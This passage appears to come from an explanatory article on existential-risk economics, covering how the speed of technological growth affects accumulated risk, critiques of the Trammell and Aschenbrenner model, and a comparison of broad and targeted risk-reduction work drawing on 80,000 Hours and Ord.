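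The conclusion is less clear if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Suppose doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly risk by 2^*ζ* (*ζ* is the Greek letter zeta). Progress through any given stage takes half as long, so the risk accumulated during that stage changes by a factor of:

2^*ζ* ÷ 2 = 2^(*ζ* − 1)

If *ζ* is 1, speed makes no difference to the accumulated risk. Doubling the speed raises that risk by about 41% if *ζ* is 1.5 and lowers it by about 29% if *ζ* is 0.5. Better safety policy can make faster progress safer, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner still find the overall effect ambiguous. The effect of speed matters most for AI, because much of the danger may come during the first transition to superintelligence. If rushing leaves too little time for safety research, *ζ* could well be above 1.

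The argument also assumes that safety keeps pace with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policies and tools improve on a fixed timetable, so speeding up only the dangerous technology turns a good chance of survival into certain catastrophe. They acknowledge that Shulman and Thornley think real policy is far from the model's ideal.

A commenter on an early version of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, however rich they are. The objection is strong because more wealth would also let rivals spend more on an arms race. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) add that the risk may not fall if countries fail to coordinate or if an AI's values become fixed early.

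In the simple model, the argument holds even if the risk peaks at a very high level, though another commenter, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, suspected otherwise. It holds because humanity has to pass through the peak whatever its speed. But if people could lower the peak by preparing for longer, going slowly might be safer.

A later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and may be high. This is an argument against stopping all progress but, as the 2024 version stresses, not against regulating dangerous technologies. In the model, growth lowers risk largely because it leads people to adopt strict safety rules sooner.

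### When broad work beats targeted work

Broad work, such as improving government decision-making or international cooperation, could reduce many risks a little, while targeted work could greatly reduce a single risk. 80,000 Hours argues that broad work is more attractive the less people know about which risk will occur, and that money should move to targeted work as the dangers become clearer.

Suppose the total risk is 5%, and the same money could fund either a broad programme that would cut every risk by 15% or a targeted one that would halve a single risk.

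| What people know | Broad programme removes | Targeted programme removes |
|---|---|---|
| Five risks seem equally likely, at 1% each | 0.75 points | 0.5 points |
| One risk is 3% and the rest add up to 2% | 0.75 points | 1.5 points |

On Ord's estimates, a broad programme would have to cut every risk by about 30% to reduce total risk as much as halving the risk from AI would. But only broad work can reduce risks that nobody has identified, which Ord puts at 1 in 30 over the next century.

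Broad work may also be less neglected. 80,000 Hours accepts that education could make society wiser and better at handling risks, but notes that American governments already spend $800 billion a year on it and private spending adds another trillion. It also guesses that work on risk factors, such as tension between great powers, usually reduces existential risk less than work on the main risks themselves.

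Research can help people decide where else to spend money. It can also have visible results even when no disaster occurs. For example, telescope surveys and better estimates of climate sensitivity both changed what scientists thought about a risk. 80,000 Hours especially favours research that compares global problems, which it said only a handful of people did full-time.

It also favours recruiting more people to work on whichever risks turn out to matter most. Someone who spent a year on personal outreach might persuade one other person with relevant expertise to join, which it calls an annual return of about 100%. That rate could not last, since 100 people doubling every year would become about 100,000 in ten years. Recruiting mainly from people who already share the field's views could worsen the selection bias in expert estimates.

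The number of recruits shows how fast a field is growing, but not how much it reduces risk. 80,000 Hours guesses that 10,000 talented people could reduce the risks by something like 1%, with each saving 1,000 lives in expectation. If 1% means one percentage point, its assumption of ten billion people implies 10,000 lives each, not 1,000. Data on past careers could not show which figure is closer to the truth.
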